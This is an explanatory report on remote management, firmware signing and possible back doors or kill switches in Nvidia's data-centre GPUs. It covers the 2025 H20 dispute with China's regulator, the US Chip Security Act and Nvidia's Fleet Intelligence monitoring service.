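# Remote management, back doors and remote attestation in data-centre GPUs

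## What remote management can do to a data-centre GPU, and what makes access a back door

A data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit) is a processor that does many calculations at once. Companies and governments buy these chips by the thousand, largely to train and run AI models, and install them in servers in buildings where few people touch the machines. After that, people work with the GPUs almost entirely over a network. Administrators read a GPU's temperature, cap its power, restart it when it hangs and replace its firmware, the software that runs on a device's own small processors, below the operating system. Such functions are called remote management when the supplier has disclosed them and an authorised party uses them.

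Some governments and customers fear that the same channels could be used as a back door or a kill switch. A back door is a means of access or control that the owner does not know about or cannot refuse. A kill switch lets someone other than the owner disable the chip. Neither would need unusual equipment, since a server that accepts a power-off command from its administrator already has most of what it would need to accept one from someone else.

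The supplier is the company that designs the chip and signs its firmware, and the operator is the company that owns or runs the servers. Nvidia is the supplier with the most public documentation on both its chips and the servers around them, so its products are the best example.

### The layers of a GPU server

The lowest layer is on the GPU itself. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes three small processors in the control system of Nvidia's H100 that do none of the AI arithmetic. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks the code that runs next. The GPU System Processor (GSP) initialises the chip and manages its resources. SEC2 handles keys and encrypted commands for confidential computing, a mode in which work runs in hardware-protected memory that the operator's own software cannot read. Nvidia publishes little about these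 processors. Gu, Valdez and colleagues inferred most of their roles by intercepting traffic between the chip and its software and comparing it with Nvidia's patents.

Remote commands reach these processors by two documented routes, through the server's operating system or through a separate management computer.

The driver is the operating system's program for controlling the GPU, but on recent Nvidia chips a good part of it runs on the GSP, a processor on the GPU, rather than on the host. Nvidia's description, which the Linux news site Phoronix reproduced in *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*, splits the driver into one portion for the server's main processor and another for the GSP. The GSP portion comes as files in the driver package, and supported GPUs use it by default, according to Nvidia's *GSP Firmware*. So an administrator who updates the driver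 also changes the firmware on the chip.

Anyone with an administrator's login on the host can work at this level, from anywhere the network allows. Nvidia's *DGX OS Connectivity Requirements*, which covers its own DGX servers, lists an inbound port for remote login and outbound ports for software packages and for Nvidia's cloud. Gu and colleagues write that, without confidential computing, host administrators can freely read and change the GPU's control registers and its memory, including customers' data. Confidential computing blocks most of this access. The researchers wrote a program that read all 16 megabytes of the H100's register space four bytes at a time, in about 4.2 million reads. With confidential computing off, 7.94% of the reads returned a value. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 fields still returned something else. No public document gives the purpose of each of those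 fields, and the researchers asked Nvidia to explain them.

The separate management computer is the baseboard management controller (BMC). It sits on the server board, has its own network port and software, and works even when the main machine is off. Nvidia's *Redfish APIs Support* lists commands that an administrator can send to the BMC of a DGX B200. They use Redfish, an industry standard for managing hardware by web request. The commands can switch the server on, force it off, cap its power, change the order of devices from which it starts, and attach a disc image from another computer as if it were a disc in the server's drive. One request uploads new firmware for the whole GPU tray. Nvidia's sample output lists 66 separate items of firmware on the server. The server normally skips a package that is no newer than the installed version, but a setting named ForceUpdate overrides this.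 That could let someone reinstall an old version with known flaws, unless the component has its own protection against downgrades.

None of those commands reads a customer's data directly. But someone who can attach a disc image and change the boot order can start the server from an operating system they choose, which gives them the host administrator's powers described above.

Standards partly determine which commands the BMC can send to the GPU. *OCP GPU & Accelerator Management Interfaces*, a draft specification by Blocker, Bodner and other engineers at Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, lists readings of temperature, power and health, a power cap, a reset, a return to default settings and firmware updates. It also includes remote attestation, in which a device sends signed fingerprints of its firmware for checking. The draft lets vendors define their own commands, so conforming to it does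 not limit what else a GPU will accept.

In *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, Nvidia's security testers report finding exploitable flaws in widely used BMC firmware and warn that a compromised BMC can give persistent, stealthy access to an entire fleet. Nvidia's *Security* page for the DGX B200 recommends a dedicated management network behind a firewall, with a VPN or similar for outside access.

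Network cards are another layer, and some are computers themselves. Nvidia's BlueField DPU, for example, has its own programmable processors, on which an operator can run a firewall or inspect traffic without involving the host. Whoever administers such a card can block or copy traffic, and can read it if it is unencrypted. A covert message to or from the server would most likely have to pass through the card.

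Monitoring software runs on top of all this and gathers readings from many machines in one place. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is one example. Such software can also control machines. The power-management program in Nvidia's *Redfish API* collects power readings through the BMC and sets limits for whole servers, GPUs, processors and memory. An account at this level may give less control over any one machine than a BMC password does, but it reaches all of them at once. If the supplier hosts the service, some of the supplier's staff could probably access it.

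### Why the signing key matters

The operator issues the passwords that control everything described so far. Firmware signing is another form of control, and the operator does not hold it.

To sign a firmware file *m*, the supplier runs it through a hash function H, which turns any file into a short fingerprint, and uses a secret private key to compute the signature *s* = Sign(private key, H(*m*)). The matching public key, or a fingerprint of it, is stored in the chip or in firmware that the chip has already checked. The device runs the file only if Verify(public key, H(*m*), *s*) returns true, and changing even one bit of *m* makes this check fail.

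Gu and colleagues traced how the GSP starts on the H100. The driver places the GSP's firmware in ordinary system memory and sends the FSP a message with the address of the first piece of code, its hash, public keys and signature. The FSP copies that code into the chip, verifies it and lets it run. The code then does the same for the main GSP firmware. This is a secure boot, in which each stage runs the next only if its signature is valid. The hardware and unchangeable first code at the bottom of the chain are the root of trust. On some boards, a separate Microchip controller also checks the FSP's firmware.

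These checks protect well against outsiders. Nvidia says that the DGX B200 does not allow unsigned firmware to be flashed, so an attacker with a stolen BMC password still cannot install their own code by the normal route. But a valid signature shows only that the holder of the signing key approved those exact bytes, not what the bytes do. The GSP initialises the GPU and manages its resources, so a new version of its firmware, signed with that key, could in principle slow the chip, prevent it from starting or report false readings, and still pass every check.

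The signing key has limits, because firmware can do only what the circuits permit and somebody has to deliver it to the machine. If a server never contacts the supplier, the operator controls delivery. The supplier may then be unable to install the firmware it writes, and the operator can install only firmware that the supplier has signed. An operator who found a suspicious function could not remove it, because the edited file would no longer carry a valid signature. Reading the file may also be hard. Nvidia encrypts DGX B200 firmware with a different key for each class, and the component that checks the signature, or a more trusted one, decrypts it.

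### Telling management from a back door

There is no agreed technical definition of a back door. Zdziarski (2016), in *Backdoor*, proposed that a mechanism must subvert the purposes disclosed to the owner, be active without the owner's consent, and be controlled by an undisclosed party. Consent that the owner cannot withdraw does not count. Thomas and Francillon, in *Backdoors*, compare what the developer designed, what the device really does, and what the user expects. A back door is present, at least in part, in the developer's design and the device's real behaviour, but is missing from what the user expects.

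Both definitions require concealment, so they exclude access that is disclosed. Suppose a law required every GPU to contain a switch that let a government turn it off, and manufacturers disclosed it in every manual. Under Zdziarski's test, the switch would not be a back door, because the owner would know about it. His own example is a disclosed government power to install software through updates, which he calls "much worse than a backdoor" and would treat in law as a surveillance tool. Whether the switch counts as a back door doesn't matter to a buyer who worries that the chips will stop working, so the definition above also covers access that the owner cannot refuse.

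Nvidia draws the line between management and a back door differently. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it contrasts optional software that the user controls with a switch hard-wired into the chip, and says its own diagnostics and patches work with the user's "knowledge and consent". Knowledge and consent are sensible criteria, but the contrast between software and hardware is less helpful because signed firmware falls between the two. Firmware is software that anyone with the signing key can change, but it runs inside the chip and the owner cannot rewrite it.

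A working test that does not depend on where the function lives has five questions:

1. Has the supplier disclosed the function?
2. Has the owner authorised it?
3. Can the owner refuse or remove it?
4. Does it have a limited scope?
5. Does its use leave a record that the owner can read?

A function is a back door if the answer to the first or third question is "no". Those two answers mostly settle whether it is authorised, since nobody can authorise what they have never heard of, but the authorisation question is still needed to identify a disclosed function that someone has switched on without asking. A function that fails the last two questions, because it has unlimited scope and no log, may still be legitimate, but the owner then relies on whoever controls it to behave well.

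Zdziarski uses "owner" to mean whoever is entitled to control access to the computer, which for a rented GPU is normally the operator. The customer who rents it may not know about functions that the operator has fully authorised.

| | Temperature monitor | Signed firmware update | Licence check | Undocumented command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed? | Yes | The mechanism, yes; the content, only as far as the release notes go | Yes | No |
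| Authorised? | Yes, through an account | Yes, if the operator starts it | Yes, by deploying the feature | No |
| Refusable? | Yes | Yes, at the price of missing fixes | Only by giving up the feature | Not until someone finds it |
| Limited? | Yes, it reads a number | Hardly | Yes, to the speed of one feature | Unknown |
| Recorded? | Perhaps not | The version, not the behaviour | Yes, in a text log | Unknown |

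The temperature monitor changes nothing on the GPU, and failing to log each reading does little harm. It could still become a back door if the readings went to someone the owner had not been told about, because temperature and power use show roughly when a machine is busy.

The licence check is a harder case because it is the nearest thing to a kill switch that Nvidia openly sells. The company's vGPU software divides one physical GPU among several virtual machines, each of which needs a licence from a server. According to Nvidia's *Licensing* page, which uses an H100 as its example, a virtual machine that starts without a licence runs at full speed for 20 minutes, after which its computing performance drops to an idle level. One that had a licence and loses contact with the server has seven days by default before it starts to slow. A valid licence restores full capability at once. For the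 graphics versions, Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* says that an unlicensed machine falls to 15 frames per second after 20 minutes and to 3 after a day, when CUDA, Nvidia's system for general computing on GPUs, stops working. For some other uses, Nvidia enforces licensing only by contract, not through the software.

Although a data-centre GPU running vGPU almost stops when a message from a licence server fails to arrive, this still counts as management. Nvidia describes the limits in detail, the operator chooses to deploy the feature, and the enforcement described on the *Licensing* page applies only to vGPU virtual machines. On Windows, licensing events are recorded in a plain-text file, whose location is in Nvidia's *Troubleshooting* guide. Operators can also run the licence server locally instead of using Nvidia's cloud service, which lets them change the seven-day period.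 The case for calling it management is weakest on the third question, because an operator who has built a business on vGPU and uses the cloud service cannot easily stop using it. If that service stopped issuing licences, for commercial reasons or on a government's order, the slowdown would begin about a week later. Nvidia already ships a remote limit on GPU performance in software, so the idea is not technically far-fetched, but none of this is evidence of a hidden switch in the chip.

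The test matters most for signed updates. A supplier could issue two updates for the same GPU, one that corrects a fault in power management and another that makes the same correction but adds a few lines that shut the chip down when it receives a certain message. The supplier would sign both with the same key, the operator would upload both with the same command, and the chip would accept both after the same check. In each case the inventory would then show a new version number. Attestation would identify the installed package but not describe its behaviour. The second update installs a kill switch, and it differs from the first, which is maintenance, only in its content and in what the supplier told the owner about it.

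Zdziarski makes the same point with a milder example, an update that adds a licensing component. An owner who is told about it in advance can decide whether to accept it, but a supplier that sends it unannounced has broken the understanding on which the owner agreed to updates. The same code for Nvidia's licence check could therefore be management in one release and a back door in another. Zdziarski also concludes that an honest update service becomes a back door when a secret court order makes the manufacturer send hostile code to a customer. Any answer to whether a GPU has a back door thus applies to a particular firmware version and may not hold for the next.

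Refusing updates is a poor way to guard against the supplier, because suppliers also use updates to fix security flaws. An operator who stays on an old version is easier for everyone else to attack.

The remaining case, the undocumented command, fails the first question and therefore the second and third. Not every undocumented function is sinister. Chips have many of them, and the 1,042 unexplained registers on the H100 may well be harmless. An undocumented function matters if it lets someone cross a boundary that the owner relies on. Even then, the motive may be unclear. Thomas and Francillon note that manufacturers often explain such functions as leftover debugging tools, and sometimes that is true. Zdziarski found a service on iPhones that bypassed the encryption of backups and that users could not turn off. Apple said it was for diagnostics, and Zdziarski thought the intent part of his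 own test could be argued either way. The owner is equally exposed whatever the motive. Many such commands would be ordinary management if they were documented and the owner could turn them off.

### What covert access needs

Thomas and Francillon divide every back door into four parts: an input source, a trigger, a payload and the privileged state that the payload reaches. For a GPU in a server, these parts can conveniently be combined into three requirements.

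First, there must be code or circuits with enough privilege to have a significant effect. Of the layers above, the candidates are the GSP or BMC firmware, the driver, a network card and the silicon itself.

Second, there must be a trigger, a condition that sets off the action. It could be a password, a particular pattern in the data a program sends to the GPU, or an undocumented command number.

Third, there must be a path for the trigger to come in or the data to go out. Stealing data needs an outward route with enough capacity for whatever the thief wants, and model weights are large. Shutting a chip down may need only a few bytes inwards. It may need no message at all, since Thomas and Francillon count the system clock as a possible input source, and a date could then be the trigger. The trigger can also be the absence of a message, as in the licence check. A machine that slows down when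 it loses contact with a server will also slow down if the owner unplugs the network, so a step that defeats most covert access would set off this kind.

### Four adversaries

Who could put those three things in place depends on what they already hold.

An outside attacker starts without access and has to steal a password, exploit a flaw or obtain a signing key. Signatures and isolated management networks mainly defend against this kind of attacker. If one hijacks a legitimate update service, Zdziarski would call the result a compromised mechanism rather than a back door, because the manufacturer's intent has not changed.

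The operator controls the building, the administrator accounts and the BMC. As an adversary, it threatens customers who rent the machines, and confidential computing exists largely to keep it out of their data. Gu and colleagues describe a threat model in which a host administrator controls the operating system and can reach the GPU through the BMC, flash its firmware and remove the card. The model excludes expensive physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe the connections inside. It also excludes loss of service, because whoever controls the host can always switch the GPU off, whatever the chip's settings.

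An insider is a person at the operator or the supplier who misuses legitimate access. An insider at the operator has a BMC or host password and can do no more than the operator can. An insider at the supplier might have access to the source code or the firmware-signing system, and could then produce firmware that looks exactly like the company's.

The last adversary is the supplier, acting alone or under a government's orders. It designs the circuits, writes and signs the firmware, and issues the manuals from which the owner learns what to expect. Because the supplier signs the firmware, a valid signature does not protect the owner against it. The threat model for confidential computing does not list Nvidia as an adversary, and it could hardly do so, since the certificates used to verify that a GPU is genuine lead back to Nvidia's own root.

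## Statements and draft laws: the dispute over back doors in Nvidia's H20

China's internet regulator treats Nvidia as a possible adversary. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned the company over the H20, a data-centre GPU that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to stay within US export limits. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the US government had blocked sales of the chip in April and lifted the block about two weeks before the summons. Nvidia expected to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s.

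### What the regulator alleged

The CAC told Nvidia to explain the "backdoor safety risks" of the H20 and hand over supporting material. In its public statement, which Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* gives in English, the CAC said that serious security problems in Nvidia's chips had recently come to light, that US lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry tracking features, and that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. The state news agency Xinhua was more cautious about the first point, writing in *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) that the chips "have been alleged" to pose such risks.

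The CAC named no firmware version, command or circuit that others could check. It argued roughly that Americans can build a remote shut-off and some want one, so the H20 might contain one. That is a decent reason to ask questions, but the same argument would apply if the chip had no hidden switch.

The CAC did not name the experts either. Its source may have been a Reuters story about Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who once worked as a particle physicist and designed chips. Foster said that the technology to track chips after sale was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's products, and independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed. Foster also wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. If the CAC was relying on this story, the experts had agreed about tracking, while the remote shut-off was one legislator's plan.

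State-linked media went further. On 10 August, the outlet Yuyuan Tantian published *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025). According to The Sun Malaysia, Yuyuan Tantian insisted that hardware back doors could give Nvidia's chips functions such as remote shutdown, while People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, demanded "convincing security proofs". Yuyuan Tantian's claim was about what was possible, and could be made without access to an H20.

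China's policy on later chips is hard to interpret as a technical judgement about back doors. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* describes a government wary of American control over its supply of high-end GPUs. Yet in January 2026 China cleared three of its largest technology companies to buy the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Washington Examiner. The report presents the decision as a balance between China's need for AI chips and its wish to encourage domestic ones. The clearance could mean that Chinese inspectors were satisfied, or only that China's need for the chips outweighed its concerns about them.

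### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia first responded through a spokesperson, who told the Associated Press that its chips contain no back doors giving anyone "a remote way to access or control them". On 5 August it published a longer response, the blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) reported that Nvidia issued a Chinese version the next day.

In its post, NVIDIA first addresses the "pundits and policymakers", most of them in Washington, who want kill switches built into GPUs, and then people who suspect that the switches already exist. It tells both groups that its GPUs "do not and should not have" them. NVIDIA spends nearly all of the rest of the post arguing that GPUs should not have kill switches.

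Nvidia argues that a built-in switch would create a dangerous single point of control. Anyone who found or stole the means of operating it would have the same power as its intended user, and Nvidia's GPUs are used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar as well as data centres. Nvidia also argues that adding a deliberate flaw would reverse established policy. The law requires companies to fix vulnerabilities, and when researchers discovered Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in ordinary processors, governments and industry rushed to remove them. Nvidia says good security comes from several layers of protection, so that no single failure can bring a system down.

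One objection is that phones already have remote-wipe and find-my-phone features, so GPUs could have similar ones. Nvidia answers that those features are optional software under the user's control, whereas a hard-wired switch would be permanent. It compares the switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. The comparison is better than the distinction it illustrates, because a driver would object to the dealer's remote whether it worked through wiring or software, even if the manual disclosed it, and the same goes for signed firmware.

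Much of this is persuasive as policy, but it is thin evidence about the H20, because the danger of a back door does not show that the chip lacks one. The post does support an argument from incentives. Nvidia would lose a great many customers if anyone found a back door, so it has good reason not to install one on its own initiative. That is much less reassuring if a government orders a supplier to install one, since the supplier might not have a choice. Nvidia also recommends internal testing and independent validation, but it cites no test report, laboratory or firmware version.

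A remote system can slow an Nvidia GPU wherever an operator has deployed the vGPU licence check, and the phrase "no kill switches" does not rule this out.

### The Clipper chip

Nvidia cites the example of Clipper, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 as an initiative of the National Security Agency. The chip used a secret algorithm to scramble communications such as telephone calls. The government kept a means of unscrambling them through key escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the secret key and can use it when the law allows. Nvidia says that researchers found fundamental flaws in the system and that the government's access destroyed users' confidence in it. The government dropped the programme after a public backlash.

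Clipper was a publicly known back door, so it would not meet a definition that requires concealment, such as Zdziarski's. But the owner of the device could not remove the access it gave, and in that respect Nvidia's comparison with a compulsory kill switch holds. Both give a government lasting power over equipment that belongs to someone else, and both create a secret worth stealing. The harm is different, because Clipper exposed what people said, while a kill switch would stop a machine from working, which the owner would notice at once.

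Nvidia's comparison with Clipper proves little about the H20, and Nvidia took a risk in making it. Clipper shows that the US government once wanted built-in access to a commercial product, and Yuyuan Tantian took up the example in its article on American back doors. But the government announced Clipper publicly and lost the debate over it, so the failed programme is poor evidence of the secret switch that the CAC suspected.

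### The Chip Security Act

The dispute stemmed from an American bill that had not become law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga's House bill of the same name is nearly identical. The bill was meant to stop smuggling. It would give the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require advanced chips to carry "chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" before export. A licence holder who learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with would have to report it.

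Neither version included a kill switch or Foster's idea of stopping unlicensed chips from booting. But both would require Commerce to study further measures within a year, including "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, and then to impose any it judged appropriate. A chip whose functionality an outsider can modify is similar to one with a kill switch, so a Chinese official reading the bill in July 2025 had some reason to worry about future exports, though the bill gave no reason to think that the H20 already contained such a feature.

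By then, the bill's drafters were moving away from the idea. A proposed replacement text dated 15 July 2025, about two weeks before the summons, added a clause on kill switches and made on-site audits an acceptable mechanism (U.S. House of Representatives, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a revised bill on 26 March 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026) by a vote of 42–0 (Bill Huizenga's office, *UNANIMOUS*). In June, Huizenga offered a similar text as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

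Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the main provisions of the March text. Set beside the other versions, they show how the obligations loosened:

| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a mechanism must verify | The chip's location | Whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip | Whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip |
| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year | One year |
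| Reports of diversion or tampering | Compulsory | Compulsory | At Commerce's discretion |
| Further mechanisms that Commerce judges appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

The change in the first row matters most for the back-door question, since there are ways to establish that nobody has smuggled a chip without asking the chip anything. The June text names four kinds of mechanism:

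- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination
- periodic attestations by a US-headquartered company, or another body that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all the chips
- a location check in which a trusted server exchanges signals with the chip, using secure software or firmware
- any other mechanism, or combination, that convinces Commerce that nobody has diverted the chip

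An "attestation" here is a company's declaration about its stock, not the cryptographic protocol of the same name. An exporter that used audits would need no new code on the GPU. Commerce would decide which mechanisms to accept, however, and could set different rules for different regions and companies. Audits may also be the easiest option to cheat. Rehman, who supports the bill and disclaims legal expertise, complains that "periodic" audits may give the inspected companies time to move incriminating items elsewhere before the auditors come.

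The clause on kill switches is weaker than its supporters suggest. In the June text, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary" of Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop or slow down outside a permitted area. A companion provision covers location checks that need physical changes to hardware. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, describes the clause as an explicit prohibition. Read literally, the clause only limits how the law can be interpreted, so Commerce could not claim that this law ordered it to demand a kill switch. It does not forbid a company to build one or affect the government's powers under other laws. It would still make a secret mandate harder to defend in court, and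 would put on public record that Congress did not ask for a kill switch.

By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). On 8 December a senior House Republican released a negotiated defence bill of more than 4,000 pages. It contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and the House could vote on it that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). The Chip Security Act is one of the bill's three chip measures, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relays Bloomberg. The text was due before the House Rules Committee on 9 December and then needed a final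 vote in both chambers (Techkoll, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*, 2026). The negotiated wording may differ from the June amendment, so readers may want to check the kill-switch clause in any law Congress enacts.

### Would a location check be a back door?

The Action Fund's case that a location check would not be a back door is fairly strong. The check it has in mind measures how long a signal takes to reach the chip and return, which limits how far away the chip can be and places it within about 50 miles. The software would be public, use the same authenticated channels that Nvidia already uses for remote attestation, and run separately from customers' work. It could not slow the chip, so a GPU moved to another country would fail the check but keep computing.

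Such a check does well on disclosure and scope, two of the five questions in the working test for back doors, but refusal is more difficult. In support, the Action Fund quotes Nvidia's post that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". Nvidia wrote "optional software features", but the Action Fund leaves out "optional", and a check that the law requires is not optional in the ordinary sense.

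Even so, an owner could probably refuse it. If the exporter may use audits instead, the owner can avoid the software altogether. If Commerce insists on the software, the owner can still block its traffic. The owner would then be reported to the authorities or lose future supplies, but the chip would keep running under the owner's control. If the chip needed a successful check to run, however, refusal would shut it down.

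The comparison with Clipper is weaker for a location check than for a kill switch. The Action Fund points out that a location check needs no new hardware, cannot read anybody's data and would be under companies' control. The second point is the strongest, because Clipper's back door was meant for reading private communications. The first is less reassuring, because a supplier that can add the check through signed software could later extend it the same way.

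The Action Fund's third point, that location data would stay with companies unless they found a problem, goes beyond the text of the bill. Under both the May 2025 and June 2026 texts, Commerce may verify the location and ownership of exported chips itself and keep a record of where each one is and who uses it. A foreign customer worried about American surveillance could reasonably object to that, even if the software is harmless.

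### Is the technology ready?

The chip industry's main objection is that tracking requirements may not be feasible. In July 2025 trade bodies including the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider "burdensome" tracking requirements and to have the technology reviewed first, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The associations also argued that many data centres are "air-gapped", or not connected to outside networks. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

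The check is "untested" only at large scale. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100. It also cites estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that the firmware update might cost less than a million dollars and that a worldwide system might need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total. These sums are tiny beside Nvidia's revenue. The Action Fund complains that the industry opposes deployment and then cites the lack of deployment as proof that the idea won't work. That complaint is reasonable, but a prototype on a few machines is weak evidence of how the check would perform against dishonest owners. The air-gap objection mostly disappears if Commerce accepts audits.

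The companies may be more concerned that foreign buyers might distrust any chip that an American law requires someone to track, and turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. The H20 dispute lends this some support, since the CAC cited the lawmakers' proposal when it summoned Nvidia. Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*, citing NBC News, reports that six firms that specialise in tracking shipments of sensitive technology signed a letter backing the bill. They argued that it would make American chip companies more competitive, though they may also expect it to increase demand for their own services.

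In November 2026 Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, undercut the industry's position by telling MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately accepted that the company could meet the location requirements. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) repeats his statement that they "never put anything in writing" but that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

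Foster's account is plausible, given the H100 demonstration, but he has a stake in the dispute and no document supports his account. It is also unclear how much of it was new. The Action Fund quotes Nvidia as having already called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop", but Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports the magazine's judgement that the private admission went further than anything Nvidia had said publicly.

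If Foster is right, Nvidia could track its chips, which is one of the two claims the CAC's statement attributed to unnamed experts. His account does not show that Nvidia was tracking chips through the H20, and it does not support the other claim, about remote shutdown. It also does not contradict Nvidia's denial, because Nvidia may be able to build such a feature without having built it.

Foster told the magazine that he plans a stricter bill in the new year, under which advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate and someone would have to verify the licence before the chip could connect. This bill is much closer to what the CAC said it feared. The Action Fund's argument that a location check cannot stop a GPU might not apply to it, depending on what happens to a chip without a licence.

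### What statements can establish

Nvidia's denial carries some weight because, if it proved false, customers and investors could sue and regulators in several countries could punish the company. The CAC also cited Chinese cybersecurity law when it demanded explanations, which gave Nvidia another reason to answer carefully.

Nvidia's denial is also easier to refute than the CAC's accusation. Nvidia said that none of its chips has a back door, so a working demonstration on one H20 would disprove the denial. No single test could disprove the accusation, because the CAC never specified what the H20 was supposed to contain, and an inspector who found nothing could have missed a back door.

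But a sincere denial shows only what the people who issued it believed. They might not know about a back door that an insider had added to the firmware, and a company under a secret government order might have to deny one it knew about. Nvidia's post also ends with a promise that its chips will never have back doors. Nobody could have checked that promise in August 2025, because it covers firmware that Nvidia had yet to write.

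Nvidia could make its denial narrower and more useful by listing every command that can slow or stop an H20 running a particular firmware version, and saying who can send each one. If somebody then found a command missing from the list, Nvidia could not attribute the omission to a disagreement about the meaning of "back door".

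## Product documents and open code: Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Product documents can be better evidence than a general denial, because they describe specific functions that an operator can test. Nvidia has published a good deal about Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service, including the source code of the program that customers install. The service is also the Nvidia product closest to the tracking the CAC complained about.

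### The agent and the data it sends

Fleet Intelligence consists of a cloud service and an agent, a program that the operator installs on each GPU server. According to Nvidia's *Architecture*, readings pass from the GPU through the driver to the query library NVML, then to the monitoring program Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), and then to the agent. The agent separately reads the state of the server's processor, memory, disks, network and operating system.

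The agent sends nothing to Nvidia until the operator enrols the machine. According to Nvidia's *Usage*, an administrator runs a command with a token from Nvidia's website, and the agent exchanges the token for the credentials it needs to upload data. It then sends encrypted web requests to a service that Nvidia hosts. A second command, "unenroll", deletes the credentials and the service's addresses.

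By default, an enrolled agent sends health data every minute, an inventory every hour and evidence for an integrity check once a day, according to Nvidia's *Configuration*. The operator can turn each of these off. The health data include temperature, power, clock speed, utilisation and errors. The inventory includes software versions, network interfaces and a unique identifier for the machine. Nvidia's *Settings* gives a default retention period of 365 days, which the customer can change.

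Utilisation figures show when a customer is busy, though none of this data is the customer's model or training data. The service also checks each machine against Nvidia's database of known vulnerabilities, so an outsider who broke into an account could find out which servers lack security fixes.

For the integrity check, the agent collects signed firmware measurements from the GPU and sends them to Nvidia's attestation service, which compares them with reference values and returns a pass or fail. Customers can also run the check on demand.

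Monitoring covers more GPU generations than the integrity check does. When Nvidia made the service generally available in May 2026, monitoring covered Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. A later version added the older Ampere and Ada Lovelace chips, according to the release notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*. The integrity check works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and Nvidia's *RPM Installation* limits it further to machines not running confidential computing. The H20 is a Hopper chip, so Fleet Intelligence can report its temperature but cannot check its firmware.

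### What the open code covers

In its May post, Nvidia described the agent as "read-only", meaning that it does not change the server's configuration, and said that it was releasing the source code so that customers could audit it. Nvidia's *fleet-intelligence-agent* (2026) shows that the code was already public in March, under a licence that lets anyone read, change and rebuild it. Customers can also check the output without reading any code by running the agent in offline mode, which writes its readings to a local file instead of sending them. Nvidia's example run takes five minutes.

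However, the agent's installation instructions require a package called "datacenter-gpu-manager-4-proprietary", which contains DCGM. Nvidia's May post lists DCGM among its open-source tools. Both labels could be accurate if Nvidia publishes part of DCGM's source and ships the rest only as compiled code, as the package's name suggests. Nvidia calls the agent "read-only" but does not use that term for DCGM. The agent also builds on GPUd, an open-source monitoring program whose code a careful auditor would have to read too.

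DCGM runs on top of the driver and the GPU's own firmware, and the agent sends its data to a service on Nvidia's computers. An audit of the agent can establish what it requests and sends, but not whether the readings are true or what Nvidia does with them. It would also miss a hidden function in the firmware.

Installing the agent requires root access, which is full control of the operating system. Nvidia's usage guide does not name the account the agent then runs under, but the guide's commands for starting the agent and reading its local connection both use root privileges, so it probably runs as root. An operator could confirm this with a single command. If it does run as root, the operating system would not stop it from changing settings, and it is read-only only because Nvidia's programmers did not write code that changes them.

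Even the current version of the agent is not entirely read-only, because it can inject faults for testing. Nvidia documents this function, which is local, off by default and fairly harmless.

### Why "read-only" applies to one version

The operator controls updates to the agent. Under Nvidia's instructions, administrators download and install each new package themselves, after which the agent restarts. The instructions include no way for Nvidia to push a new version onto the server. DCGM comes from an Nvidia software repository that the operator adds to the server, so a routine upgrade of the whole system could replace it without anyone thinking about Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia controls changes to the cloud service.

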